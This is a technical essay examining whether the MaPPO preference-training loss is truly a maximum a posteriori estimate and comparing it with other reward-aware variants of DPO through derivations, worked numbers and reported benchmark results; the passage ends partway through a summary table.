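The MaPPO loss is not a maximum a posteriori estimate in the usual sense. A prior has to be fixed before the data arrive, like the belief about the coin before the three tosses. Lan and colleagues multiply the Bradley-Terry likelihood by a factor that they call the prior probability of the rewards, and the product gives the MaPPO loss. This factor is a function of the trainable rewards, as a prior here should be, but it changes with the verdict and has no peak at the value that the reward scores suggest. The loss may still train good models, but calling the factor a prior gives no extra reason to expect that.

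### From likelihood to loss

Write $a$ and $b$ for the trainable rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The Bradley-Terry likelihood of the verdict is $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, and the factor is

$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^a+e^b}{e^a+e^{\Delta b}}.$$

Its numerator cancels the denominator of the likelihood, so the product is

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^{\Delta b}}=\sigma(a-\Delta b).$$

Minus the logarithm of this is the MaPPO loss, once implicit rewards replace $a$ and $b$.

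The January 2026 version of the paper inverts the fraction, and the latest version corrects it. For the implicit rewards in the earlier worked example (0.2 and −0.5) and $\Delta=0.04$, the likelihood is 0.67, the factor is 0.83 and the loss is 0.59. The inverted fraction would give a factor of 1.20 and a loss of 0.22. Both versions state the same final loss, so this looks like a misprint rather than a mistake in the method.

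The cancellation alone does not show that the MaPPO loss is a MAP estimate, because any loss on a preference pair can be written in the same form. Dividing the exponential of minus the loss by the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives a factor that can be called a prior. Multiplying that factor by the likelihood and taking the negative log then recovers the loss. IPO's squared error would therefore count as a MAP estimate, and so would a loss that favours the rejected answer. Whether the MaPPO loss is a MAP estimate depends on whether its extra factor behaves like a prior.

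### A factor that depends on the winner

Suppose answers A and B have external scores of 0.95 and 0.91, and their current implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. If an annotator prefers A, the factor is 0.86. If the annotator prefers B, the answers swap places in the formula and the factor is 1.39, even if the gap between the external scores stays at 0.04. The "prior" weight of the same rewards therefore depends on the annotator's preference, although a prior is supposed to be set before that preference is observed.

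In the experiments of Lan and colleagues, B could never be the chosen answer, because the reward model marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen. This hides the problem but brings back the double counting described in the coin example. The label only records which score is higher, so it adds no information once both scores are known. MaPPO still treats the label as a noisy observation and the gap between the scores as separate prior knowledge.

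Human verdicts would be separate evidence, but if ten people judged the same pair, the MaPPO loss would still include the factor ten times, once per verdict. A MAP estimate includes its prior only once, however much data there is, which is why the coin's prior mattered a great deal after three tosses and hardly at all after 300.

### The shape of the factor

Lan and colleagues say that the factor always lies between 0 and 1. When the reward gap is below one, this is true only if $b$ is negative. The table fixes the chosen answer's reward at zero and the gap at 0.04.

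| Reward of the rejected answer, $b$ | Factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −4 | 0.55 |
| −30 | 0.77 |
| −100 | 0.98 |

The external scores lie between 0 and 1, but this does not restrict $b$, the reward being trained. In MaPPO, $b$ is positive whenever the rejected answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model. This can easily happen when the two answers are nearly tied and similarly worded.

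A probability density can exceed one, so the large values in the table alone do not rule out the factor as a prior. Its behaviour at the two ends is more of a problem. Between 0 and −4 it discourages training from lowering the rejected answer's reward, as intended. Below −4 it climbs back towards one, so it barely penalises the most extreme rewards. In the positive direction it grows without limit. If a score gap of 0.04 were prior knowledge about the margin, the prior should peak at a margin of about 0.04, but the factor has no peak there.

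The factor also approaches one as $a$ grows for any fixed $b$, so its integral is infinite and no constant can rescale it into a distribution over rewards. Improper priors like this, such as the flat prior, are acceptable when the data are informative enough to give the posterior a finite integral. The data here are not informative enough. The product $\sigma(a-\Delta b)$ stays close to one over an unlimited range, so the posterior has neither a finite integral nor a maximum. DPO with a single preference judgement per pair has the same problem, which a prior would normally fix.

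The loss is not a maximum likelihood estimate under some other model of how people choose either, because the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts don't generally sum to one. With a gap of $\Delta=0.04$ and both implicit rewards at 0.5, each verdict gets a probability of 0.62, so the sum is 1.24. With both at −0.5, the sum is 0.76. The sum is one only if $\Delta=1$, which is DPO, or if the two implicit rewards add up to zero.

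### The constant that no longer cancels

In DPO's derivation, the uncomputable term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share it. Once the rejected answer's reward has a coefficient, the subtraction is incomplete:

$$r(x,y_w)-\Delta\,r(x,y_l)=\hat r_w-\Delta\,\hat r_l+(1-\Delta)\,\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term vanishes only when $\Delta=1$. The January version includes $Z(x)$ in the closed form but omits the term from the loss without comment. The latest version defines the implicit reward without $Z(x)$.

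In the earlier three-answer table, answer B had a reward of 1, A had a reward of 0, and $\log Z$ was 0.77 with $\beta=1$. After the logistic function is applied, the two rewards differ by 0.23. If B is preferred to A, the MaPPO loss is 0.31 when computed from the rewards and 0.51 when computed from the implicit rewards at the optimum. The DPO loss is 0.31 in both cases.

The new definition is defensible. If the reward is *defined* as $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the sum that defines $Z(x)$ becomes the sum of the tuned model's probabilities, so $Z(x)$ equals exactly one and nothing is missing from the loss. But the definition also fixes an absolute level of reward for each prompt, which DPO never needed.

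Adding one to every reward for a prompt leaves all preferences and the optimal policy unchanged, but it shifts the expression inside MaPPO's logistic function by $1-\Delta$, which is 0.96 for the printer pair and 0.1 for a pair with a gap of 0.9. A true prior could also give some reward levels more probability than others, since someone might have beliefs about how good a typical answer is, but it would have to specify the expected level. MaPPO sets the level by definition and doesn't use the level of the external scores.

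The same property is useful in training. If the loss kept DPO's invariance, it would lose its main protection against likelihood displacement.

### The reply from Lan and colleagues

Lan and colleagues present the factor as one choice among many. They argue that priors usually come from domain experts, that other forms are acceptable, and that theirs has the advantage of a simple loss. They also compare its structure to the Dirichlet distribution, the standard prior in topic models, which infer the themes of documents from word counts. But the Dirichlet distribution integrates to one and does not change with the documents it is applied to, so the two are similar only in the form of their formulas.

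Their more substantial reply is Proposition C.1, which concerns alternative priors that would change only the coefficient on the rejected answer. Changing such a prior is equivalent to changing the coefficient for each pair. If the new coefficient has the form

$$g(r_w,r_l)=T(r_w)-T(r_l)$$

for some function $T$ of the external scores, it is also equivalent to keeping the MaPPO formula and replacing the reward model's score $r$ with $T(r)$. Lan and colleagues conclude that testing several reward models covers a meaningful family of priors.

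The proposition is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions and covers only a narrow family. Any coefficient of the form $T(r_w)-T(r_l)$ is zero when the two scores are equal, so an expert could not keep half of the usual downward push on a tied answer by changing the reward model.

More importantly, the wider class excludes every prior on the margin $a-b$ except the flat one. A prior that depends only on the margin gives a loss that depends only on the margin. A loss of the form $-\log\sigma(a-gb)$ has this property only if $g=1$, in which case the prior is flat and the method is DPO. No choice of $g$ can therefore express the belief that two answers are probably about 0.2 apart.

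The class is also too broad because it includes the fixed coefficient of 0.95 in *DPO-Shift*, which contains no information about rewards. The proposition therefore supports describing MaPPO as DPO with a coefficient for each pair, and the Bayesian account adds little to that description.

### Worked MAP estimates of the margin

A MAP estimate of the margin is easy to construct. Suppose a reward model puts one answer 0.2 ahead of another on the Bradley-Terry scale, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Express this as a Gaussian prior on the margin $m$, with mean 0.2 and variance $v$. After one win for the higher-scored answer, the loss on the pair is

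$$-\log\sigma(m)+\frac{(m-0.2)^2}{2v}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m=0.2+v\,\sigma(-m).$$

The solution is about 0.56 with a variance of 1 and about 0.24 with a variance of 0.1, which expresses more trust in the scores. Since $\sigma(-m)$ cannot exceed one, a single verdict moves the estimate by at most $v$.

Imaginary data can express the same belief. Suppose the two answers had been compared nine times before the real comparison, and the higher-scored one had won 55% of those comparisons, or 4.95. If it also wins the real one, it has 5.95 wins out of 10, and the estimate is $\log(5.95/4.05)\approx0.38$. The table adds two other possible outcomes.

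| Prior on the margin | After one win | After one loss | After ten wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (DPO) | infinite | minus infinite | infinite |
| Gaussian, mean 0.2, variance 1 | 0.56 | −0.24 | 1.72 |
| Gaussian, mean 0.2, variance 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Nine imaginary comparisons | 0.38 | −0.02 | 1.31 |

All the estimates outside the first row are finite. Each prior is the same whether the higher-scored answer wins or loses, and it has less influence as real verdicts accumulate. MAP estimates are awkward in one respect, because the posterior's peak moves when the unknown is put on a different scale. With the nine imaginary comparisons, the estimated margin is 0.38 if the posterior is a density over the margin. If the same posterior is expressed as a density over the win rate, it peaks at 62%, a margin of 0.48.

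These examples need a score gap on the scale of the Bradley-Terry model and a variance that sets how far to trust the scores. MaPPO uses neither. If the printer scores went through the logistic function, the prior should be centred on the raw gap of about 0.63, not on 0.04. MaPPO avoids an extra hyperparameter partly because it leaves out the variance.

A prior on the margin would keep the margin finite but, unlike MaPPO, would not discourage a shared fall in both answers' probabilities. MaPPO's best margin, however, is infinite whenever the gap is above zero. A separate prior on each answer's implicit reward could both keep the margin finite and discourage a shared fall. For example, suppose the priors are Gaussian with means of 0.2 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each. After one win for the first answer, the estimates are 0.38 and −0.18. The margin is still 0.56, but each reward now has its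 own finite target.

Cal-DPO's squared penalties resemble priors of this kind, but they depend on the preference label, as MaPPO's factor does, because their centres are positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. Centring the penalties on external scores would remove this dependence, but the level of those scores would still have to be aligned with that of the implicit rewards.

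### Where the variance could come from

Bayesian reward models estimate how uncertain each score is. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to a reward model trained in the ordinary way. This method fits a Gaussian around the peak of a posterior, and the more sharply the posterior curves there, the narrower the Gaussian. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper applies the method only to the LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that are trained while the rest of the network stays frozen. The result is a Gaussian distribution over the reward of each answer, centred on the reward predicted by the MAP parameters, with "MAP" used in its standard sense.

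In the one-pair example, with a prior variance of 1, the MAP margin after one win was 0.56. The Laplace approximation gives this margin a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with 1 before the verdict. The full posterior therefore shows that one verdict has barely reduced the uncertainty about the margin, whereas the estimate alone suggests that the first answer is clearly better.

If a reward model's errors on two answers are independent, the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. Errors on two answers to the same prompt are probably positively correlated, which would make the variance of the gap smaller because part of the error cancels. Either way, the reward model could supply both the centre and the variance of a prior on the margin.

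Doing this requires separating noise in the judgements from uncertainty about the reward itself. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier reward models that estimate the two separately. Only uncertainty about the reward belongs in the prior's variance, because the logistic function in the likelihood already accounts for noisy judgements. The paper's own method treats the reward as unknown and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations, using a prior chosen so that the posterior has the same mathematical form. A prior on rewards can also build in optimism or pessimism about answers that nobody has judged.

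Lan and colleagues include an uncertainty-aware reward model in their tests, but the MaPPO loss uses only one score per answer. Two pairs with the same score gap therefore have the same coefficient, however unsure the reward model is about one of them.

Better estimates of uncertainty would not fix the double counting. If the reward model that sets the prior also picks the winner, the verdict adds no evidence, so the posterior equals the prior. The likelihood term should then disappear, leaving the squared distance between the margin and the score gap. Cardinal DPO, which Whitfill and Slocum trained on reward-model scores, has this form. Combining a likelihood with a score-based prior makes more sense when people supply the verdicts and a separately trained model supplies the scores.

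### PIPA's prior over answers

Prior-informed preference alignment (PIPA) uses prior knowledge in a different place. Li, Wang and Liu (ICML 2025) start with single answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and aim to estimate $p(y\mid x,\text{correct})$, the distribution of correct answers to a prompt. Maximum likelihood estimation of this distribution is supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, which ignores the incorrect ones. The incorrect answers are informative only if some assumption links the two groups. PIPA states such an assumption explicitly and calls it the prior.

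The first version, PIPA-M, assumes that correct and incorrect answers together follow a known distribution, that of a frozen language model. Write $f(y\mid x)$ for the model being trained, which represents the correct answers, and $g(x)$ for the chance that an answer to this prompt is correct. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x,y)=\frac{f(y\mid x)\,g(x)}{p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Training makes this probability high for answers labelled correct and low for the others. Suppose the frozen model gives an answer a probability of 0.10 and half of all answers to the prompt are correct. If the trained model gives it 0.15, the implied chance that it is correct is 0.75.

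Because this probability cannot exceed one, the trained model can assign the answer a probability of at most 0.20. In theory, the prior therefore sets a hard limit that DPO lacks. The practical algorithm clips the ratio for incorrect answers. For correct answers, its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning plus a term that trains $g$, and neither enforces the limit.

PIPA-N, the second version, assumes instead that the *incorrect* answers follow the frozen model's distribution. The odds of correctness become

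$$\frac{f(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

In the same example, the odds are 1.5 and the chance of being correct is 0.60. The odds have no upper limit, so this assumption does not cap the trained model's probabilities.

Li and colleagues show that DPO fits the same framework. It makes the PIPA-N assumption about the rejected answers, treats the two labels as equally common, and uses a loss on pairs. A short calculation makes the connection visible. Suppose that one of two answers came from $f$ and the other from the frozen model. The probability that the first is the one from $f$ is

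$$\frac{f(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y_2)}{f(y_1)\,p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y_2)+f(y_2)\,p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y_1)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{f(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y_1)}-\log\frac{f(y_2)}{p_{\mathrm{prior}}(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the DPO probability with $\beta=1$. On this reading, DPO assumes that rejected answers are typical output of the reference model. That assumption fits MaPPO's experiments poorly, because the rejected answer there is the worst of eight.

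Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, makes the same assumption as PIPA-N. KTO sets the ratio of bad to good answers with a formula based on the KL divergence, whereas PIPA-N learns $g$ from the data. PIPA can also work token by token, so that the correct early steps of a failed solution keep their own labels.

Li and colleagues report that PIPA improves on existing algorithms by 3–10% on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. PIPA differs from those algorithms in its loss and labels as well as its assumptions, so the prior may account for only part of the gain. They describe the method as maximum likelihood with prior constraints, not as MAP estimation. Enough contrary evidence can override a Gaussian prior, but no amount of data overrides a constraint, so a wrong assumption about the frozen model remains in the final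 estimate.

### Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation

MaPPO's name closely resembles that of maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in 2018, mainly for control tasks such as moving simulated robots. MPO treats success as an event whose probability grows exponentially with reward, and infers which actions a successful agent would probably have taken. It does this by alternating between the two steps of expectation-maximisation, a general statistical procedure.

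The first step takes actions from the current policy and weights each by its exponentiated reward. If the current policy were the reference model and the scale were one, applying this step once to the three-answer table would turn the reference column into the optimal column. The second step fits the policy's parameters to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood, with a prior centred on the parameters' current values. In practice, a limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy serves as this prior.

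The "a posteriori" in MPO's name refers to that second step, which uses a prior over the policy's parameters to keep each update small. The prior's centre does not depend on which of the sampled actions turn out well. MaPPO has no corresponding term, since its factor concerns the rewards of two particular answers.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues extended the approach to preference data in 2024. Li and colleagues say this version splits the likelihood of the labels into a target distribution and a hidden distribution, then solves for them with expectation-maximisation. It can learn from good answers, bad answers or both, and the answers need not be paired. Unpaired answers have no reward gap, so MaPPO's coefficient could not be applied to them.

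## How do other methods use reward scores with comparisons?

A prior on the margin gives training a stopping point. Several methods achieve this without Bayesian language by giving the loss a target that depends on the reward scores. Others use the scores only to change how strongly training pushes two answers apart. Two example pairs illustrate the difference. One is a near-tie, in which the rewards differ by $\delta=0.2$ on the Bradley-Terry scale, so the better answer would win 55% of comparisons. The other is a clear pair, in which they differ by 2.94 and the better answer would win 95%.

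Most of these losses depend only on the margin $m$, so their gradients share the form

$$-\beta\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The number $w$ sets how strongly training changes the pair's margin, widening it when $w$ is positive and narrowing it when $w$ is negative. In DPO, $w=\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair and never reaches zero.

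### A larger lead for a larger gap

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number $o$ from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m-o),\qquad w=\sigma(o-m).$$

The justification for offset DPO adds random noise to each implicit reward. DPO maximises the chance that the chosen answer has the higher noisy reward, and offset DPO maximises the chance that its noisy reward is higher by at least $o$. The same formula gives the chance of a win when annotators can declare a tie, with $o$ as the threshold. The offset grows with the gap between the two answers' reward scores, so a clearly better answer has to lead by more.

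If the offset equals the gap, the push starts at 0.55 for the near-tie and 0.95 for the clear pair. Every pair then gets a stronger push than in DPO, even if its answers hardly differ. By default, however, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the gap. The loss becomes $\log(1+\delta e^{-m})$, with a push of $\delta/(\delta+e^{m})$, which starts at 0.17 for the near-tie and 0.75 for the clear pair. Any gap below one makes the offset negative, so the loss can be small even when the chosen answer trails slightly. Close to an exact tie, the loss is roughly proportional to the gap, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

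The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored reviews from 0 to 2, with negative ones at 0.5 or below and positive ones at 1.5 or above. Because the offset used the logarithm of the gap between two scores, it was zero or more for reviews of opposite sentiment and negative for reviews of the same sentiment. Amini and colleagues trained DPO and offset DPO at 14 values of $\beta$ and looked for models that no other model beat on both sentiment and divergence from the starting point. Offset DPO produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and 66% of them with 7,500. It reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm, but needed a divergence of about 1 to reach that reward with the raw gap.

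Offset DPO also helped most when data was scarce in a task to make a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 examples, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while offset DPO nearly halved it. With 10,000, their results were much closer.

The evidence from summarisation is weaker. Two six-billion-parameter models, one trained with DPO and the other with offset DPO, learned from Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the summaries the models wrote, and chose those from offset DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from an even split.

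### Matching the margin to the gap

Adding an offset to DPO changes the margin at which its gradient fades, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a loss with a finite target. The developers had noticed that DPO "unlearned" rejected answers even when they were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. Their reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) trains the margin to equal the reward gap multiplied by a constant $\eta$.

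RPO needs a measure of the distance between margin and gap. The Nemotron developers turned both into win probabilities, $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(\eta\delta)$, and minimised the KL divergence between them. The alternative is half the squared difference. The two pushes are

$$w_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma(\eta\delta)-\sigma(m),\qquad w_{\mathrm{sq}}=\eta\delta-m.$$

With $\eta=1$, both are zero at a margin of 0.2 for the near-tie and 2.94 for the clear pair. Cardinal DPO, which Whitfill and Slocum tested, uses the squared version.

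RPO's push reverses once the margin exceeds the target. Under MaPPO, the margin between the two printer answers grew to about 28 at $\beta=0.1$, probably mostly because of training on other pairs. If their raw scores differ by 0.63, RPO's push at that margin would be −0.35, which would shrink the margin.

RPO does not, however, correct a fall in both answers' log-probabilities. In the near-tie from the comparison of MaPPO's and DPO's gradients, the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 30. The margin is 2.5 and the target is 0.2, so RPO's push is −0.37. This correctly raises the rejected answer's probability but also lowers the chosen answer's further, whereas MaPPO would raise it. The Nemotron developers had seen both probabilities fall under DPO, and in both stages they added a small supervised loss on the chosen answers.

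They ran DPO once and then RPO three times, each time starting from the previous model and using it as the reference. The table gives scores for conversation (MT-Bench), school mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
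| RPO, first round | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, second round | 8.31 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, third round | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

The first round of RPO improved everything measured, but the loss was not the only thing that changed. RPO started from the DPO-trained model and used 300,000 examples that had passed a looser quality filter, whereas DPO had used 160,000. A second stage of DPO on the new examples would have shown how much of the jump in instruction following came from the data.

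*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, shows that RPO includes several older losses as special cases. An infinite target gives DPO. Squared distance gives IPO when the target is one half for every pair, and reward distillation when the targets are a reward model's own score gaps. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) covers the related case of ratings.

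### REBEL's repeated regression

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, arrive at the squared version from reinforcement learning. In each round the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then minimises

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2.$$

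Here $1/\eta$ takes the place of $\beta$. REBEL doesn't need a label for the winner, since the sign of the reward gap indicates which answer is better.

This loss uses the model from the start of each round as its reference, so the target is finite within a round but grows without limit over repeated rounds. A perfect fit gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$, so $T$ perfect rounds give a model proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{T\eta r}$. After three such rounds, the margin relative to the original model would be 0.6 for the near-tie and 8.8 for the clear pair. The same calculation applies to Nemotron's three rounds of RPO, which also replaced the reference model each round.

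Gao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\eta$, the best model from $T$ rounds comes close to any competitor whose answers the training data cover. The shortfall in average reward is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the regression and $C$ is the largest ratio between the competitor's probability for an answer and the probability under the sampling distribution. For language models $C$ can be enormous. A competitor that makes each token of one 300-token answer 10% more probable already has a $C$ of at least 2.6 trillion, so the regression would have to be almost perfect for the bound to mean much.

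The experiments are more persuasive because one of them changes little except the loss. For their iterative DPO baseline, Gao and colleagues kept REBEL's procedure but reduced each reward gap to a win-or-lose label and replaced the regression with the DPO loss. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. REBEL won 55.1% of comparisons and iterative DPO 47.2% at 1.4 billion parameters, and 70.2% and 63.1% at 2.8 billion. The standard deviation across three runs was about 1.3 points, so the difference between the methods is much larger than the variation between runs.

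A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For both methods, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and the best and worst formed the pair. After one round of training on the same data, REBEL led DPO by 48.3% to 44.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for length, but only by 41.8% to 41.6% without it. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO scored 34.0. Two more rounds of REBEL lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

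### Labels between zero and one

A reward gap can also enter the loss as a probability. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 for noisy labels, replaces the certain verdict with a probability $\hat p$ that the first answer is better:

$$-\hat p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad w=\hat p-\sigma(m).$$

If $\hat p$ is computed from the scores as $\sigma(\eta\delta)$, this loss is the same as RPO with the KL distance, apart from a constant that does not affect training. If $\hat p$ is instead a single estimate of the noise rate for the whole dataset, as in the original proposal, the loss uses the same $\hat p$ for every pair, regardless of its scores.

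Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, object to the way this loss treats ties. At $\hat p=0.5$ it pulls the margin back to zero, and they would rather leave two equally good answers alone. Their alternative replaces the chosen answer's probability with $\pi(y_1)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-\hat p}$, a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, and swaps the weights for the rejected answer. The two averages partly cancel, which leaves

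$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big),\qquad w=(2\hat p-1)\,\sigma\big(-(2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

An exact tie now has no effect on training. For any other pair, the multiplier $2\hat p-1$ weakens the training signal for both answers equally, whereas MaPPO's coefficient weakens it only for the rejected one.

Conservative and geometric DPO make the same first update, because at $m=0$ both pushes equal $\hat p-0.5$, which is 0.05 for the near-tie and 0.45 for the clear pair. On the near-tie, conservative DPO stops increasing the margin at 0.2, while geometric DPO slowly continues to increase it. Its push is still 0.027 at a margin of 10.

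Furuta and colleagues tested both on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. They computed $\hat p$ from the probabilities that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to each of the two answers being better. Most of these labels were above 0.95 in the usual preference datasets, and soft and hard labels barely differ in that range, so the researchers built pairs whose answers were more closely matched. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answers to its own.

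| Training data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Ordinary soft labels did no better than win-or-lose labels on three of the four datasets, and clearly worse on plans. Conservative DPO wrote the least popular answers, even though it was the most accurate of the three methods at predicting which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. On plans that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had helped to write, DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% and 66.3%.

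Furuta and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and illustrate it with a toy problem of 100 actions, in which the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. Conservative DPO learned the rewards accurately, but its most probable action stayed at that peak, while DPO and geometric DPO moved to better actions. This result reflects the choice of $\beta$ more than the use of soft labels. Because its rewards were accurate, conservative DPO had found the exact optimum of reward minus divergence at $\beta=1$. That optimum can favour a mediocre answer if the reference model gives it high probability, as in the three-answer table, where B ranked above C until a lower $\beta$ reversed the order.

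DPO overestimates reward gaps, which has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so a fair test of soft labels has to tune $\beta$ separately for each method. In a sweep on the plans data, DPO did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO at 0.3. Geometric DPO's best value was higher partly because its multiplier $2\hat p-1$ already shrinks the effective $\beta$.

### Scores for single answers

Reward models score answers one at a time, and people can rate them that way too, so pairs are not strictly necessary. Chen and colleagues, whose pairwise loss NCA came up as a remedy for displacement, designed it and a companion, InfoNCA, for any number $K$ of scored answers to the same prompt. Both begin by converting the scores into weights that sum to one:

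$$\omega_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is the probability that answer $i$ came from the optimal model, assuming that one of the $K$ answers did and the rest came from the reference model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on high-scoring answers.

InfoNCA trains the implicit rewards to reproduce these weights:

$$-\sum_i \omega_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}.$$

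With two answers, the InfoNCA loss is the conservative DPO loss with $\hat p=\sigma(\delta/\alpha)$, so it is also the RPO loss with the KL distance. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the better answer and the loss becomes the DPO loss. InfoNCA fixes only the differences between implicit rewards, so the implicit rewards of all the answers can fall together.

NCA treats each answer separately:

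$$-\sum_i\Big[\omega_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big].$$

The first term raises an answer's implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance at $\hat r_i=\log(K\omega_i)$, which is positive for answers with more than the average share of the weight. With two answers and $\alpha=1$, the targets are 0.10 and −0.11 for the near-tie, and 0.64 and −2.30 for the clear pair. The margins are the same as RPO's, but the chosen answer's implicit reward also has its own target, so lowering both rewards together can't meet the objective.

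That level is only approximately right. The derivation of NCA sets $\beta=1$, so $\hat r=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and at its optimum $e^{\hat r}$ averages exactly one over the reference model's answers. Engineers usually set $\beta$ much lower, which makes the average of $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$ less than one for every model that differs from its reference. A model can still meet the targets on its training answers, but only by lowering the probability of other answers, as with Cal-DPO.

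Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 10. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 7.34, NCA 7.52 and InfoNCA 7.63. The improvement seems to come more from the extra answers than from the size of the gaps between scores. With only two answers per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as DPO's 7.34 and 90.6%.

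NCA showed its largest advantage over DPO without using reward scores. Chen and colleagues compared DPO with the win-or-lose version of NCA on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5% across eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics before preference training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. A larger Mistral model went from 56.3% to 50.1% with DPO and to 57.9% with NCA. In this experiment, it mattered that training kept the probability of correct answers from falling.

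Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), which dates from 2025, sets an exact level for each answer and needs no second answer in the loss. It replaces an answer's score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Over the reference model's own answers, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like (provided exact ties are rare). The sum that nobody could compute for DPO then has a simple value:

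$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The loss is the squared difference between the implicit reward and $q-\beta\log Z$. At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77. An answer at the 77th percentile therefore keeps its probability, one at the top becomes ten times as probable, and the median answer becomes about one-fifteenth as probable.

When both answers in a pair are poor by the reference model's standards, QRPO lowers the probability of both, whereas MaPPO raises that of the better one. However, quantiles discard the size of the gap between reward scores. MaPPO's experiments sample eight answers for each prompt. If these were also used to estimate the quantiles, the best and worst answers would have quantiles of 1 and 0.125, giving a target margin of 0.875 even if their scores were 0.95 and 0.91. QRPO would therefore treat the printer question as a clear win for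 the better answer.

### Where each loss stops pushing

The table gives the margin at which each loss stops widening the gap between two answers, for a pair considered alone, with $\eta=\alpha=1$. "Never" means that the loss keeps widening the gap, but more and more weakly.

| Loss | Near-tie ($\delta=0.2$) | Clear pair ($\delta=2.94$) | Exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | never | never | never |
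| Offset DPO, offset equal to the gap | never | never | never |
| Offset DPO, logarithm of the gap | never | never | no update |
| MaPPO | never | never | never, but only the chosen answer moves |
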